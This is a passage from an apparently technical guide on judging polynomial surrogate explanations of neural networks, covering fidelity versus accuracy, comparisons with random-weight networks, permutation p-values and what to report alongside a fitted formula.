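In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how far fidelity to the network and accuracy about the world can diverge for polynomials of degree 1. The paper's linearity score is the R² of the best linear surrogate for the network's predictions. Eshbaugh compared this score with the accuracy of three models on the true outcomes: the network, the linear surrogate and a linear baseline fitted directly to the data.

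| Task | Linearity score | Baseline R² | Network R² | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The first task checked that the linearity score works. The function x·sin(x) is symmetric about zero, so the best line through it is flat. But a low score does not rule out a close fit by a short polynomial. With x spread evenly between −4 and 4, as in the experiment, a constant, an x² term and an x⁴ term account for about 94% of the function's variance.

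On the insurance data, the linear surrogate missed only 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, but the network's R² was just 0.09 higher than the baseline's. A surrogate can therefore match a network closely and still miss all of the network's improvement over the baseline.

It is less clear why the surrogate did so much worse than the baseline. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the gap of 0.11 is the part of the network's error that a linear correction would remove, which would raise the network's R² to 0.98. Training would normally have removed such a simple error, so the gap may be partly due to how the surrogate was fitted or to the choice of test data.

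For the third task, Eshbaugh trained on Californian house values in the middle 80% of incomes and tested on the middle and both extremes:

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest income group, the surrogate was more accurate than the network, though it matched the network no more closely than it did in the middle group. This extra accuracy does not make it a better explanation, because an analyst who used the surrogate to check how well the network handles expensive areas would overestimate the network's accuracy there.

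Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest group to the network's nonlinearity there. Part of the drop may come from R² itself, because the network's output probably varies less within a narrow band of incomes.

### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. The paper argues that explanations of networks need similar safeguards and proposes running the same explanation method on networks with random weights.

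In one experiment, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. It did better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than it did with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights.

For a polynomial, the test could work like this:

1. Choose a score, such as the R² of the best ten-term polynomial.
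2. Create 20 networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on each of them with the same inputs, including the selection of terms.
4. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of the 20 scores as high, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19. Step 3 has to include selecting the terms, because choosing the best ten out of 286 will find some pattern in almost any function.

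A trained network might well fail this test. Belrose and Rigg point out that randomly initialised networks tend to be simple, so polynomials may fit them very closely. Failing would mean that the close fit is no evidence that training produced a simple function. The formula would not be wrong, since it would still reproduce the trained network's outputs.

The analyst learns more by putting the inputs and outputs on a common scale and testing whether a coefficient is larger than in random networks. Testing all 285 monomials separately at the 5% level would produce about 14 false positives, the mistake that the salmon illustrates. Comparing the largest coefficient in the trained network with the largest in each random one avoids this because it is a single test.

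The choice of comparison depends on the question. For example, to see which terms a network learns when the inputs are unrelated to the outcomes, an analyst can train networks on the same inputs with the outcomes shuffled. This test takes longer because the analyst has to train each network.

### The question asked

A common defence of surrogates is that they only have to answer the question asked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, arguing that there is no single correct explanation of a network and that the best one depends on which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors.

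In the correlated example, x1² predicts the network's outputs well as long as x1 and x2 continue to move together, but it is a bad explanation of what happens when x2 changes alone. Claiming that x2 is irrelevant requires evidence that no equally good formula contains x2. A polynomial in the inputs also can't describe the network's internal steps, which somebody editing its weights needs to know.

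This defence is sound as long as the analyst states the question before fitting the formula. Otherwise the analyst can defend any formula by choosing a question it answers. Asking fewer questions doesn't remove the ambiguity between formulas. If several formulas answer all the original questions perfectly, they also answer any subset of them perfectly, and other formulas may too.

### What to report with a polynomial

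The paper recommends stating the target of an explanation, its remaining error, its uncertainty, the alternatives and the comparisons with random or otherwise altered networks. For a polynomial, this means reporting:

1. The question that the formula should answer, and whether the output is a score, a probability or something else.
2. The unit, zero point and range of every input, the correlations between inputs, and the method of masking if the variables are on-off.
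3. The candidate terms, the limits on degree and length, and how the analyst chose among the formulas.
4. R² on inputs that played no part in the fit, the largest errors, and the agreement between the slopes of the formula and the network.
5. The same measures on at least one other distribution, preferably one that the network is likely to encounter.
6. How often each term survives refitting on resampled data, and other formulas of similar length that fit about as well.
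7. The accuracy on true outcomes of the network, the formula, and a polynomial of the same length fitted directly to the data.
8. The result of the same procedure on random networks, if the formula is supposed to show what the network has learned.

Most of this takes little time once the fitting code exists, since an analyst can run a small network on thousands of new inputs in seconds. The direct fit in item 7 is especially worth doing, because if it is as accurate as the network, it may be simplest to use that polynomial and discard the network.
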